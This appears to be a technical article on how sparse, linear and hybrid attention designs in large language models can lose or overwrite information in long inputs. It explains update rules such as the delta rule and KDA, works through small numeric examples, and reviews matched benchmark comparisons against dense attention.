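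V4 uses learned weights rather than a plain average, and it rescales the pooled vectors before attention, so the figures above are closer to a worst case. The weights can favour a name or a number over the small words around it. But the layer sets them when it stores the entry, using only the tokens being pooled and their positions, so they can't reflect a question that comes half a million tokens later. If a sentence in a maintenance log contains a pressure, a date and a technician's initials, the weights have to divide the entry among all three before anyone asks about one of them.

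Selecting the entry again doesn't recover the lost detail, because the entry contains the same mixture for every later token. But traces of the detail may survive in neighbouring entries, since each token's vector in the upper layers also contains information from the tokens around it.

### Blocks and their boundaries

MiniMax's blocks keep each token exact, but they limit how many places a layer can read. Each group of heads reads 16 blocks, one of which is always the current one. If a question depends on 100 facts scattered across a long report, the four groups can together read at most 60 distant blocks in one layer. Other layers, or the same layer at later tokens, have to read the rest. DeepSeek's token-by-token selection can reach far more places with the same budget of 2,048 tokens.

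A 50-token passage at a random position has a 38% chance of being split between two 128-token blocks. Each part then needs its own high-scoring token to be selected. A clause might mention the boiler just before the boundary and give the exception just after it, and the layer could select only the block that mentions the boiler. Token selection can similarly keep the main words of a sentence and skip a "not". These are inferences from the selection rules, and mixing between neighbouring tokens in earlier layers should make both failures less common.

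Lai and colleagues varied the block size while keeping the number of selected tokens constant. As blocks grew from 32 tokens to 64 and then 128, scores on the RULER suite rose from 72.5 to 72.8 and 73.8 with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but fell from 66.1 to 65.3 and 64.6 with inputs of 32,000 tokens. Lai and colleagues see no clear degradation, and differences this small may well be noise. If the decline at 32,000 tokens is real, though, large blocks could hurt performance more at the lengths for which developers adopt sparse attention.

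Nawrot and colleagues found a larger effect in Quest, a method that selects pages of the KV cache. Quest did worse than a token-level method when the needles were random strings of symbols, which produce keys that are hard to tell apart, but it did better on natural stories. Coarse selection may therefore be riskier for serial numbers, hashes and log entries than for prose.

### Is the budget too small, or is the selection wrong?

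A sparse model that gives a wrong answer may have attended to too few tokens or to the wrong ones. Wang, Razanajato and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Dense Attention is Necessary?*, separated these two causes with what they call an oracle. The oracle computes dense attention in full, averages the weights over the heads, keeps the k tokens with the highest average, and recomputes attention over those alone. This saves no computation, but it shows how well a model could perform with a budget of k tokens if its indexer matched dense attention's ranking.

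The oracle was applied to the ordinary attention layers of several Qwen models, which were tested on 13 mostly retrieval-based tasks in the style of RULER. With a budget of 2,048 tokens for each query, four large models scored within 0.7 points of their dense versions at 128,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B, for instance, scored 96.67 with the oracle and 96.46 without it. The older Qwen3-8B lost 0.92 points at 32,000 tokens. With a budget of 256 tokens, a five-hundredth of the input, Qwen3.5-27B lost only 0.56 points at 128,000 tokens.

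A budget of 256 tokens was nearly sufficient when each query could choose its own. Making 64 consecutive tokens share one selection speeds up prompt processing, but at that budget it lowered the four large models' scores from about 96 to about 80. The failures were concentrated in tasks such as extracting common words and finding one key among many. With a shared budget of 2,048, the models still scored between 95.1 and 96.6.

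On these tasks, reading very little is mostly harmless if each token gets the right selection. Wang, Razanajato and colleagues also trained small indexers to imitate the oracle, and these kept scores at or above the dense level at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The evidence is limited because the prompts and scoring scripts aren't public, the dense scores are close to the maximum, and an average over 13 tasks can hide rare misses. The experiments also stop at 128,000 tokens and don't involve V4's pooling.

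Nawrot and colleagues paint a less comfortable picture. They tested six methods that add sparse attention to an existing model without further training, using Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The damage depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Share of attention skipped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One question about one document | 95% | Little loss with any method |
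| Several facts at once, such as 16 questions about a story | 80–90% | Substantial loss |
| Collecting or linking information from across the text | 50–67% | Loss with some methods |

A developer who tested only single questions would conclude that skipping 95% is safe. Averaging over all nine tasks would also hide the problem.

These findings seem to conflict with those for the oracle, which skipped more than 98% with almost no loss in performance. The most likely explanation is that the six methods select less well. While processing the prompt, they estimate importance roughly and share selections across many queries, much like the oracle's weakest setting. DeepSeek and MiniMax train their indexers, and their models select separately for each token, so these models should tolerate more skipping. But the two studies also used different models and tasks, so selection quality may not explain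 the whole gap.

Nawrot and colleagues found that reading a twentieth of the input lowered scores by 33% relative to dense attention at 16,000 tokens, 26% at 32,000 and 20% at 64,000, averaged over all tasks and methods. Longer inputs therefore tolerate skipping a larger share. DeepSeek, however, reads a fixed number of tokens, so the share it reads halves whenever the input doubles. In Nawrot and colleagues' experiments, reading about 1,600 tokens lowered scores by roughly 20% at 16,000 tokens and 26% at 32,000. They conclude that the number of tokens read should grow with the input, but more slowly. Neither study shows whether a fixed 2,048 tokens is enough for an input of a million tokens.

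### When V4-Flash declares what it will read

Ho and colleagues tested selection in V4-Flash. They split each input into numbered chunks and prompted the model to write down which chunks it needed before extracting anything from them. Software then hid the other chunks, so the indexer selected only from those the model had named. If the indexer often missed passages because it had too many candidates, giving it fewer should help.

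V4-Flash averaged 79.1% with a normal prompt on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 118,000 tokens. It averaged 82.1% when the prompt had it declare which chunks it would read and the rest were hidden, and 84.9% with the same prompt and nothing hidden. Hiding chunks lowered the score by 2.8 points, so the whole improvement over the normal prompt came from the change in prompt.

Having too many candidates was therefore probably not V4-Flash's main problem at these lengths. The gain from the prompt is harder to interpret. The prompt made the model generate 2.6 times as many tokens, and each token triggered a new selection, so the model may have found passages it had missed at first. It may also have reasoned more carefully.

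Two models that keep some dense layers gained almost nothing from the same prompt when nothing was hidden. Gemma-4-31B went from 86.5% to 87.0%, and Qwen-3.6-27B stayed at 84.9%. This contrast is consistent with V4-Flash recovering from indexer misses. However, the prompt lengthened the other models' answers much less, and the V4-Flash figures come from a single run. A direct test would record which entries the indexer selected when V4-Flash answered incorrectly.

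Declaring chunks failed badly when the answer depended on the whole input. On a task that asks for the most common words in a list, Gemma-4-31B scored 95.3% with the prompt alone and 70.3% when the software hid the chunks the model hadn't named. No selection of a few chunks can be enough for such a task.

### Selection can also remove distractors

The best evidence that sparse attention can beat dense attention on long inputs comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues. Their method arranges the KV cache as a tree, where each node summarises 16 entries from the level below. For each token, it opens the most promising nodes and reads only summaries of the rest. They trained a version of Qwen3-4B this way on 32,000-token inputs and tested it on much longer ones. At a million tokens, it scored 60.5 on RULER, compared with 40.0 for the best dense version, while reading 1.16% as many entries as there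 were tokens in the input.

Removing distractors is only one possible reason for that advantage. The method also renumbers the selected entries so that distances between tokens never exceed those in training. The dense versions used other techniques to handle longer distances, and one of them scored 1.6. At 32,000 tokens, where distances were within the training range for both models, the sparse model only matched that dense version. Its lead at a million tokens may therefore come largely from how it handles position.

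The oracle experiments are a cleaner test because they change what the model reads but not its weights. If distractors did much harm at 128,000 tokens, removing 98% of the input should have raised the scores. One of the four large models gained 0.21 points and the other three lost slightly. Dense scores were already around 96, which left little room for improvement, so removing input could still help on harder tests.

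Selection probably helps more with irrelevant text than with passages that resemble the right one. An indexer easily discards text unrelated to the question, which reduces dilution. But a passage that closely resembles the right one will usually score high too, so the indexer selects both. If a log contains twenty pressure readings from two boilers, an indexer may remove everything except those readings, and the model still has to pick the right one. MRCR tests this kind of confusion, so V4's scores on it are more informative than its scores on single needles.

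## How linear attention can overwrite what it has read

A sparse layer that misses a passage may still find it later, but a linear layer has only its recurrent state. If later text disturbs what the state holds about a passage, the layer has no copy to go back to. How often this happens depends on the layer's rule for updating its state, which researchers have improved considerably since the first linear models.

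### Attention without the softmax

Linear attention follows from dense attention if one leaves out the softmax. Each value then counts in proportion to the raw match between its key and the query, and the output for token $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} v_s \,(k_s \cdot q_t) = \Big(\sum_{s \le t} v_s k_s^{\top}\Big)\, q_t = S_t\, q_t .$$

The sum in brackets doesn't contain the query. The layer can therefore build it up while reading and discard each key and value afterwards. This sum is the recurrent state, and each token adds one product to it:

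$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

The product $v_t k_t^{\top}$ is a table with a row for each number in the value and a column for each number in the key. If the value and key each have 128 numbers, the state has 16,384 entries.

To look up what it stored under a key, the layer multiplies the state by a query equal to that key. If all the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, this returns exactly the right value, because the other stored values contribute zero. If the keys overlap, the other values leak into the result in proportion to the overlap. Dense attention can separate overlapping keys with the exponential in its softmax. Linear attention has no such step, so doubling the query doubles the whole output, including the leaked values.

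### Writing only the difference

The additive rule fails even in an easy case. Suppose a layer gives the same key to every mention of a boiler's pressure, and the maintenance log records a pressure setting of 1.8 bar and later one of 1.4 bar. The state then returns the sum, 3.2 bar.

The delta rule avoids this by writing only the difference from what the state already holds:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t \left(v_t - S_{t-1} k_t\right) k_t^{\top}.$$

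The layer computes $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. At 0 the token leaves the state unchanged, and at 1 the new value fully replaces the old one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* that this update is identical to one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the value read from the state and the new value. The state is therefore in effect a tiny model that trains while the large one reads. The boiler's pressure now correctly reads 1.4, but this state no longer contains 1.8, so the model would have to find last spring's setting elsewhere to answer a question about it.

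The damage is more serious when two keys overlap without being the same. In an example small enough to work by hand, each key is a pair of numbers, each value is a single number, and $\beta = 1$. The state is then also a pair of numbers.

| Write | State afterwards | Reading at (1, 0) | Reading at (0, 1) | Reading at (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 under (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 under (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
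| 5 under (0.6, 0.8) | (2.68, 4.24) | 2.68 | 4.24 | 5 |

Before the third write, the state already returns 2.2 for the key (0.6, 0.8), although nothing has been stored under it, because that key overlaps both of the others. This is 2.8 less than the intended value of 5, so the layer adds 2.8 times the key to the state, which raises the first number by 1.68 and the second by 2.24. The third item now reads back correctly, but the first two are wrong.

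The additive rule would have done worse, returning 4, 6 and 7.2. Dense attention stores the three keys separately, so it could return almost the correct value for each query. If the layer multiplies the match scores by 20 before the softmax, it returns 1.00, 2.05 and 4.94, and a larger multiplier brings these values even closer to the correct ones.

Nothing in the final state shows that the first two readings are damaged. A layer that had read only two items, 2.68 under (1, 0) and 4.24 under (0, 1), would hold the same pair of numbers. Overwriting should therefore show up in a model's answers as confusion or invention at least as often as omission, though this is an inference from the arithmetic.

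### How much a state can hold

No writing rule could have stored all three items. The key (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 times the first key plus 0.8 times the second, and the model reads a value by multiplying the state by the key. Any state that returns 1 and 2 for the first two keys must therefore return 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 for the third.

The same argument works in any number of dimensions. At most $d$ keys of dimension $d$ can be linearly independent. Any further key is a linear combination of those $d$ keys, so their readings determine its reading. The state can therefore hold at most $d$ independent associations exactly. A head with 128-dimensional keys can hold at most 128, but it can write 100,000 times over a document of 100,000 tokens.

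The limit is less strict in practice. A model has many heads in many layers, each with its own state, and a head can set $\beta$ near zero for tokens that don't matter. A state can also store more items approximately than exactly. If $n$ keys point in random directions and the layer simply adds products, the interference is roughly $\sqrt{n/d}$ times as large as the value being read. With $d = 128$, that is about 30% for 13 items, 100% for 128 and 300% for 1,280. A noisy reading can still be good enough when the model only has to choose the right token. Accuracy should therefore decline gradually as the state fills, rather than collapse at item 129.

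### Decay, for the whole head or channel by channel

Current linear layers also let old content fade, which makes room for new content. Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses in Qwen3.5, combines the delta rule with a decay factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t \left(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t\right) k_t^{\top}.$$

Each head has a single decay $\alpha_t$ at each token. At a constant value of 0.999, 37% of the old content remains after 1,000 tokens and 0.005% after 10,000. The layer computes $\alpha_t$ from each token, so it can learn to keep the value very close to 1 through a stretch of filler. But $\alpha_t$ can't fade one part of a head's state while keeping another. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the decays over any run of tokens multiply into one common factor, which shrinks everything the head held at the start of the run.

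Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) removes this restriction. It has a separate decay factor for each channel, meaning each number in the key, and so for each column of the state:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} D_t + \beta_t \left(v_t - S_{t-1} D_t k_t\right) k_t^{\top}, \qquad D_t = \mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_{t,1}, \dots, \alpha_{t,d}).$$

A KDA layer with factors 1 and 0.5 turns the state (1, 2) into (1, 1), leaving the first item intact. Gated DeltaNet applies one factor to both items, so it couldn't halve the second without halving the first. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet when all its factors are equal. In KDA, a single $\beta_t$ still controls both how much the layer erases and how much it writes. A newer variant, Gated DeltaNet-2, controls them separately.

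Moonshot introduced KDA in Kimi Linear, a model with about three KDA layers for every MLA layer, and compared it with a matching model that used dense attention. Siems and colleagues also list Z.ai, inclusionAI and Upstage among the developers that have adopted KDA.

Finer control makes better use of the state, but all of these rules are still limited to $d$ exact associations. The layer also chooses its decay factors while it reads, so, like DeepSeek-V4's pooling, they can't reflect a question that comes later.

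### Copying and recall

Two tasks show the limits of a fixed-size memory most clearly. In copying, the model has to reproduce its input word for word. In associative recall, it reads a list of word pairs, such as cherry with steel and mango with wood, and is then given one word and has to produce its partner. Because the model doesn't see that word until after the list, it has to remember every pair.

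A counting argument shows why copying must fail once a text is long enough. A state of 16,384 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can take at most $2^{262{,}144}$ different values. A random text drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries about 16.6 bits per token. Beyond about 15,800 tokens, there are more possible texts than states, so some pairs of texts must produce the same state, and the model will copy at least one text in each such pair wrongly. The argument does not apply to dense attention, because its cache grows with the text.

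*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) traces the early finding that recurrent models failed these tasks to two papers from 2024, one by Jelassi and colleagues on copying and one by Arora and colleagues on recall. Both papers predate Gated DeltaNet and KDA, so their scores don't cover those designs, but the counting argument holds for any fixed-size state.

The argument is weaker than it might seem for a large model, though. A thousand heads of the size above could in principle hold nearly 16 million random tokens, so a model with that many heads that loses a fact after a few thousand tokens hasn't run out of storage. The cause must be how it writes and reads what it stores, or how well it has learned to do so. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests that the problem is learning. In its experiments, linear layers learned to recall earlier input far more slowly than attention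 did, and it concludes that models need attention to recall anything beyond a few hundred tokens. On this account, even much longer training would probably let linear layers replace only a sliding window of a few thousand tokens.

How well linear models perform depends heavily on the kind of test. *Alleviating Forgetfulness of Linear Attention by Hybrid Sparse Attention* (2025) reports that a purely linear Gated DeltaNet model with 1.4 billion parameters came close to dense models at finding a single needle. Answering realistic questions about passages of up to 4,000 tokens was much harder for linear models. This difference is expected from the capacity limit, because finding a needle in irrelevant filler requires a layer to protect one association, whereas a real document contains many that someone might ask about.

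### What happens when a model can return to earlier states

If overwriting is what hurts linear models, saving copies of the state before later text changes it should help. *Safin-1* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests this with an architecture called MARCH, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe in detail in *MARCH* (2026).

The recurrent layer runs as usual, but every 512 tokens it saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of its state. Each checkpoint gets a short key that reflects its contents. Every later token scores these keys, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $\pi_{t,m}$ over the checkpoints $A_m$. One further option, an empty checkpoint, lets the token ignore the past. The layer then reads the checkpoints with the same query that it uses for the current state, and adds the results:

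$$o_t = S_t q_t + \sum_m \pi_{t,m} A_m q_t .$$

In the two-number example, a checkpoint saved after the second write would preserve (1, 2), and reading from it would return both early items exactly. The layer adds that result to the damaged reading from the current state, so later layers still have to decode the sum.

Memory now grows with length again, but slowly. With 128-number keys and values, one checkpoint takes an eighth of the space that a dense layer's cache would need for the same 512 tokens. Checkpoints can't restore anything that the layer overwrote before saving. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed interval will be too coarse where the state changes quickly, and that the design improves access to old states without enlarging the state itself. (The Safin team also places learned states among the checkpoints to make the model resist jailbreaks.)

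To isolate the effect, the team trained models of about 0.8 billion parameters from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens, in sequences of up to 16,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent on three measures. SQuAD consists of questions about short passages, FDA requires finding details in documents of the US Food and Drug Administration, and the last column is the average of six needle tests from RULER, three with one needle and three with several.

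| Model | SQuAD | FDA | Needle tests, 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 34.9 | 31.4 | 21.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet with checkpoints | 37.7 | 44.6 | 39.5 |
| KDA | 38.6 | 37.9 | 22.5 |
| KDA with checkpoints | 33.6 | 42.8 | 32.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 34.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 with checkpoints | 38.7 | 48.5 | 40.5 |
| Dense, 24 layers | 40.5 | 83.8 | 66.9 |

The better linear models nearly match the dense model on SQuAD, but they score less than half as high on FDA and about a third to a half as high on the needle tests. Finer control over the state helps somewhat, since in every column Gated DeltaNet-2 beats KDA, which beats Gated DeltaNet, but the gap to dense attention remains large.

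Checkpoints raised both FDA and needle scores for all three linear designs, which supports the view that the state had held the information before later text damaged it. The interval between checkpoints also mattered. A Gated DeltaNet model that saved its state every 2,048 tokens scored 30.8 on FDA, no better than one without checkpoints, and 28.0 on the needle tests. At an interval of 256 tokens, it scored 44.8 on both. Still, checkpoints closed only about a quarter of Gated DeltaNet's gap to the dense model on FDA, and they lowered KDA's SQuAD score by five points.

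At 32,000 tokens, twice the training length, the ranking reversed. The dense model scored zero on the needle tests, while Gated DeltaNet scored 15.1 and its version with checkpoints scored 31.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute the dense model's failure to the way it represents position, which didn't carry over to longer inputs. The reversal is therefore not evidence that the linear models had better memory.

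### Do the dense layers do the retrieving?

The usual reply to results like these is that large models are hybrids, whose dense layers handle retrieval. The Safin team's own experiments support this reply. When one layer in four used dense attention, Gated DeltaNet's needle score at 8,000 tokens rose from 35.7 to 73.6, above the fully dense model's 65.4.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues varied the proportion systematically. They trained models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, using six kinds of linear layer, and measured recall with RULER at lengths of up to 4,000 tokens. The recall figures below are for the larger models. Each language score is an average across six common benchmarks, both model sizes and all six kinds of linear layer.

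| Linear layers per dense layer | Recall, Gated DeltaNet | Recall, average of four designs | Language benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dense layers | 35.6 | 25.6 | 47.2 |
| 24 | 34.1 | 33.8 | 47.6 |
| 12 | 35.2 | 34.0 | 47.8 |
| 6 | 42.5 | 39.0 | 48.0 |
| 3 | 43.6 | 39.7 | 47.9 |

A fully dense model scored 42.3 on recall. Hybrids with three linear layers per dense layer, the usual proportion in Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, scored close to that or higher. Language benchmark scores barely change with the proportion, so a developer who relied on them to choose it would see little reason to include dense layers at all.

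Another test of the reply is to switch the dense layers off. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, did this in three hybrids (AI21's Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two versions of Google's RecurrentGemma), using needle prompts of up to 4,096 tokens. Without any attention heads, all three models scored zero. Repeating the document and the question, so that the recurrent layers had already processed the question before the second pass through the document, did not restore retrieval. Keeping about 15% of the heads was enough for nearly perfect scores.

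This shows how those models divide retrieval between attention and recurrent layers, but it is weaker evidence of what recurrent layers can do. A model trained with attention available gains little from learning a second way to find needles. Purely linear models, which must rely on their recurrent layers, do find them.

Zeng and colleagues found that recall depends on the linear layers too. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs and asked for the partner of one word. When they cut the network off after successive layers, its answers were no better than guesses until the twentieth layer, which has dense attention, was included. This fits the reply, but removing the contribution of the first three linear layers reduced accuracy to 1%, even though every dense layer was intact.

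They then recorded the outputs of the three linear layers just before the twentieth layer at the end of a prompt about "banana", and inserted them into a run in which the prompt asked about "ginger". The model answered with banana's partner in 99% of cases. Copying only those layers' recurrent state, one token before the end, worked just as often. The dense layer looks up the entry, but which entry it looks up depends on the recurrent state.

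Overwriting could therefore corrupt the query and cause a retrieval error even when the dense layers hold a perfect copy of the text. Nobody has shown this happening in a long input. The prompts in these experiments were very short, and when a question comes at the end of a long document, little text follows that could overwrite it.

A hybrid's recall also depends on the type of linear layer, so the dense layers aren't solely responsible for it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that RetNet, an older design whose decay doesn't depend on the text, had almost no recall even with dense layers added. MiniMax-01's linear layers use the same kind of decay, but the models in the study were much smaller, so the result may not hold for it.

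### When dense layers are few or absent

If a hybrid relies on a handful of layers for retrieval, it should retrieve less well when it has fewer of them. The results in the table above support this for Gated DeltaNet, where models with one dense layer for every 12 or 24 linear layers had no better recall than models with no dense layers.

A hybrid with few dense layers should also have fewer ways to recover when one lookup fails. Zeng and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed the linear layers that prepare the query. Qwen3.5-9B, with eight dense layers, still answered 92% of questions, because later dense layers recovered the answer from weaker signals. IBM's Granite-4.0-H models have only four dense layers out of 40, and the smaller one's accuracy fell to zero. But the number of dense layers doesn't fully explain the results, since Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has ten and fell to 34%.

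Retrieval that depends on a few layers may be easy to damage in later training. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took hybrids converted from dense models and fine-tuned them on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter HypeNet fell from 67.2% to 9.4% on one single-needle test at 256,000 tokens, but stayed at 100% on an easier needle test. The 5-billion-parameter version lost only about 10 points on the harder test.

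Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happens because each step in a worked solution depends mostly on the steps just before it, so training on such text pulls the dense layers' queries and keys towards nearby tokens. Two results support this. Fine-tuning the same 9-billion-parameter model on ordinary instructions raised its score to 78.4%. Restoring the dense layers' old query and key weights after the mathematics training recovered part of the loss, bringing the score to 19.6% on this test and from 22.8% to 42.6% on another. All the models in these experiments were hybrids, so the results don't show that a dense model would have done any better after the same training. Hybrids trained from scratch, such as Qwen3.5, may also be more robust than converted ones.

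The reply mostly holds up for hybrids with plenty of dense layers. It also implies that checkpoints should add little to such models, and the Safin team's larger experiments are consistent with this. The team added checkpoints to two Qwen3.5 models and compared them with the originals after the same further training. Scores on LongBench v2 differed by only 0.2 and 0.4 points.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash have sparse layers in place of dense ones, so when their recurrent states have lost a detail, they can recover it only if an indexer selects the right entry. The indexer selects entries for a token whose representation comes partly from those same recurrent states.

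## Experiments that change only the attention mechanism

We can infer from the mechanisms how efficient attention could lose a passage, but not how often a trained model does so. The best evidence on that comes from matched comparisons, in which two models have the same size, training data and post-training (the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and refuse harmful requests). A difference in their scores then probably comes from attention.

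The learning rate and the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights during training) can matter as well. *Linear Attention Architectures*, which compares linear designs in models of 350 million parameters, concludes that such comparisons mean little unless they report both. No published comparison of large models keeps everything except the attention mechanism the same.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | Main weakness |
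|---|---|---|
| Native Sparse Attention and a dense baseline | Data, training budget, size | Short training by current standards |
| Kimi Linear and its dense twin | Training recipe and budget | Much smaller than Kimi K3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and V3.1-Terminus | Starting weights, post-training strategy | 946 billion extra training tokens for the sparse model |
| MiniMax's sparse and dense models | Size, budget of 3 trillion tokens | No post-training |
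| One set of weights with selection on and off | Everything except selection | Can't show how sparse training changed the weights |

### Models trained side by side

In February 2025, Yuan, Gao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced Native Sparse Attention (NSA) and published an early comparison with dense attention. An NSA layer attends to pooled summaries of earlier tokens, selected blocks of tokens and a sliding window of recent tokens. The team trained two 27-billion-parameter models, one with NSA and one with dense attention, on about 270 billion tokens each. The NSA model did better on seven of nine general benchmarks and averaged 46.9% on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, against 43.7% for the dense model. The NSA model also retrieved a single planted piece of text (a "needle") from every position in inputs of 64,000 tokens.

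That is good evidence that a model trained with selection from the start can learn to work with it. But MiniMax-M2 was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as many, and a deficit might appear only in a more capable model.

Moonshot made a similar comparison for linear attention. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, trained a hybrid with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, and compared it with a model that used dense attention (MLA) throughout and an identical training recipe. A third model replaced Kimi Delta Attention with the older Gated DeltaNet. All three trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Kimi Linear* gives these scores for MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, and for RULER:

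| Model | MMLU-Pro, 4K tokens | RULER, 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (MLA) | 47.2 | 81.3 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 47.9 | 80.5 |
| Kimi Linear | 51.0 | 84.3 |

Kimi Linear scored three to four points higher than its dense counterpart on both, while the other hybrid roughly tied with its own. The result therefore depends on the kind of linear layer, and it applies only to hybrids that keep some dense layers. RULER scores are averages over many tasks, so a model with a three-point lead could still do worse on one of them.

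Moonshot went on to use the design in Kimi K3. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), K3 has 69 linear attention layers, 24 dense ones and 2.8 trillion parameters, 58 times as many as the model in the matched comparison. It is unknown whether a dense K3 would have been better or worse, and training one would be extremely expensive.

### DeepSeek's conversion of V3.1

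*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that DeepSeek built V3.2-Exp from the base weights of V3.1-Terminus, a dense model that could already handle 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate dense attention for 2.1 billion tokens, keeping the other weights frozen. It then switched on selection and trained the whole model for another 943.7 billion tokens, using the same mix of text as in V3.1's long-context training. It used the same post-training strategy for both models.

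DeepSeek found that V3.2-Exp did not perform substantially worse than V3.1-Terminus on short or long tasks. The two models had nearly equal ratings in November 2025 on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. Outside testers also ran both models on long-context questions that the models had not seen before. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on AA-LCR in reasoning mode and did consistently better on several measures in Fiction.liveBench.

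The extra training makes these results hard to interpret. V3.2-Exp was trained on 946 billion more tokens, all in sequences of 128,000 tokens. A dense model given the same extra training might have improved by more than four points. Four points on AA-LCR is also only four questions. The comparison does show that a developer can convert a large dense model to sparse attention and end up with one that is about as good on long inputs, but it doesn't rule out that selection itself hurts performance.

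### MiniMax's return to dense attention

MiniMax used linear-attention hybrids for MiniMax-Text-01 and M1 but returned to dense attention with M2. According to Chen and colleagues (2025), MiniMax-Text-01 has 456 billion parameters.

Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in a blog post, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* He writes that the team had evaluated Text-01 on benchmarks such as MMLU (exam questions), MATH and LongBench. On these the hybrid "looked just as good as pure full attention", and so did smaller hybrids. At a larger scale, however, the hybrid had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require linking several facts.

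The team then devised a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match dense attention. Sun was still not satisfied because nobody had checked whether the substitute would predict real performance at an even larger scale or whether the hybrid had other hidden weaknesses. Checking takes a lot of computation, since harder tasks need far more of it before a difference stands out from noise. Sun also warns that an experiment on last month's data might give the opposite result on this month's.

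Quality was only part of the reason, since software for linear attention was also less mature and linear layers were more sensitive to the low-precision numbers that make models cheap to run. Sun gives no scores for the multi-hop deficit, so its size is unknown.

MiniMax did publish scores for another alternative, sliding-window attention. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes attempts to convert some of M2's attention to this form and train the model further on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens.

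| Test | Dense | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Common words (RULER), 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Common words (RULER), 128K tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Several needles (RULER), 128K tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| In-context learning (HELMET) | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| Translation learned from the prompt (MTOB), from English | 44.8 | 27.2 |

A developer who looked only at MMLU, MATH and inputs of 32,000 tokens would have seen no difference. After fine-tuning, the windowed model scored higher on agent tasks simulating customer service in retail (67.5 against 62.3) but much lower on those in telecom (21.0 against 32.5). It also did significantly worse on benchmarks longer than 32,000 tokens.

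Sun suggests that the attention heads that retrieve distant text form early in pretraining and that converting the model later can hardly change them. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* calls the evidence against both linear and windowed attention definitive, but the published scores cover only windowed attention.

### What M3 does to the argument for dense attention

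Lai and colleagues, including Sun, ran the experiments behind M3, whose layers are nearly all sparse. They compared three models, each with 109 billion parameters (6 billion active) and trained on 3 trillion tokens in total. The first used dense attention throughout. The second used sparse attention after a warm-up of 40 billion tokens. The third used dense attention for 2.6 trillion tokens, then used the remaining 400 billion to warm up the indexer and train with sparse attention.

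| Test | Dense | Sparse from the start | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| HumanEval (code) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 8K tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32K tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| RULER, 128K tokens | 72.0 | – | 72.1 |
| HELMET, 128K tokens | 46.5 | – | 45.9 |

The averages are close, and the model that was sparse from the start retrieved better than the dense one. At 128,000 tokens, the converted model gained 2.2 points on tasks with several needles. It lost 2.1 on reranking and answering from retrieved documents, 1.4 on counting words, and 1.0 each on question answering and variable tracking.

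The results at 128,000 tokens are the weakest part of the comparison. The converted model first received about 140 billion tokens of additional long-context training, and Lai and colleagues don't say that the dense model did. They also list closing "the residual long-context retrieval gap" as future work, which suggests they don't consider the two models fully equal.

Even so, these results count against the general claim that efficient attention can't match dense attention. The earlier designs failed in ways that learned selection might avoid. A sliding window can't reach distant text, however relevant, while M3's indexer can pick any block. To test this, Lai and colleagues gave a model a fixed window with the same token budget. It predicted text from agent tasks worse than the sparse model did throughout training.

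Sun's point about evaluation still applies, though. Text-01 also looked as good as dense attention on average scores, and its deficit appeared only at a larger scale and in multi-step reasoning. The sparse models in the comparison are about a quarter of Text-01's size. None of them had gone through post-training, and their agent results are perplexities, which a rare miss barely changes. The converted model did slightly worse on variable tracking, the closest thing to a multi-hop test at 128,000 tokens.

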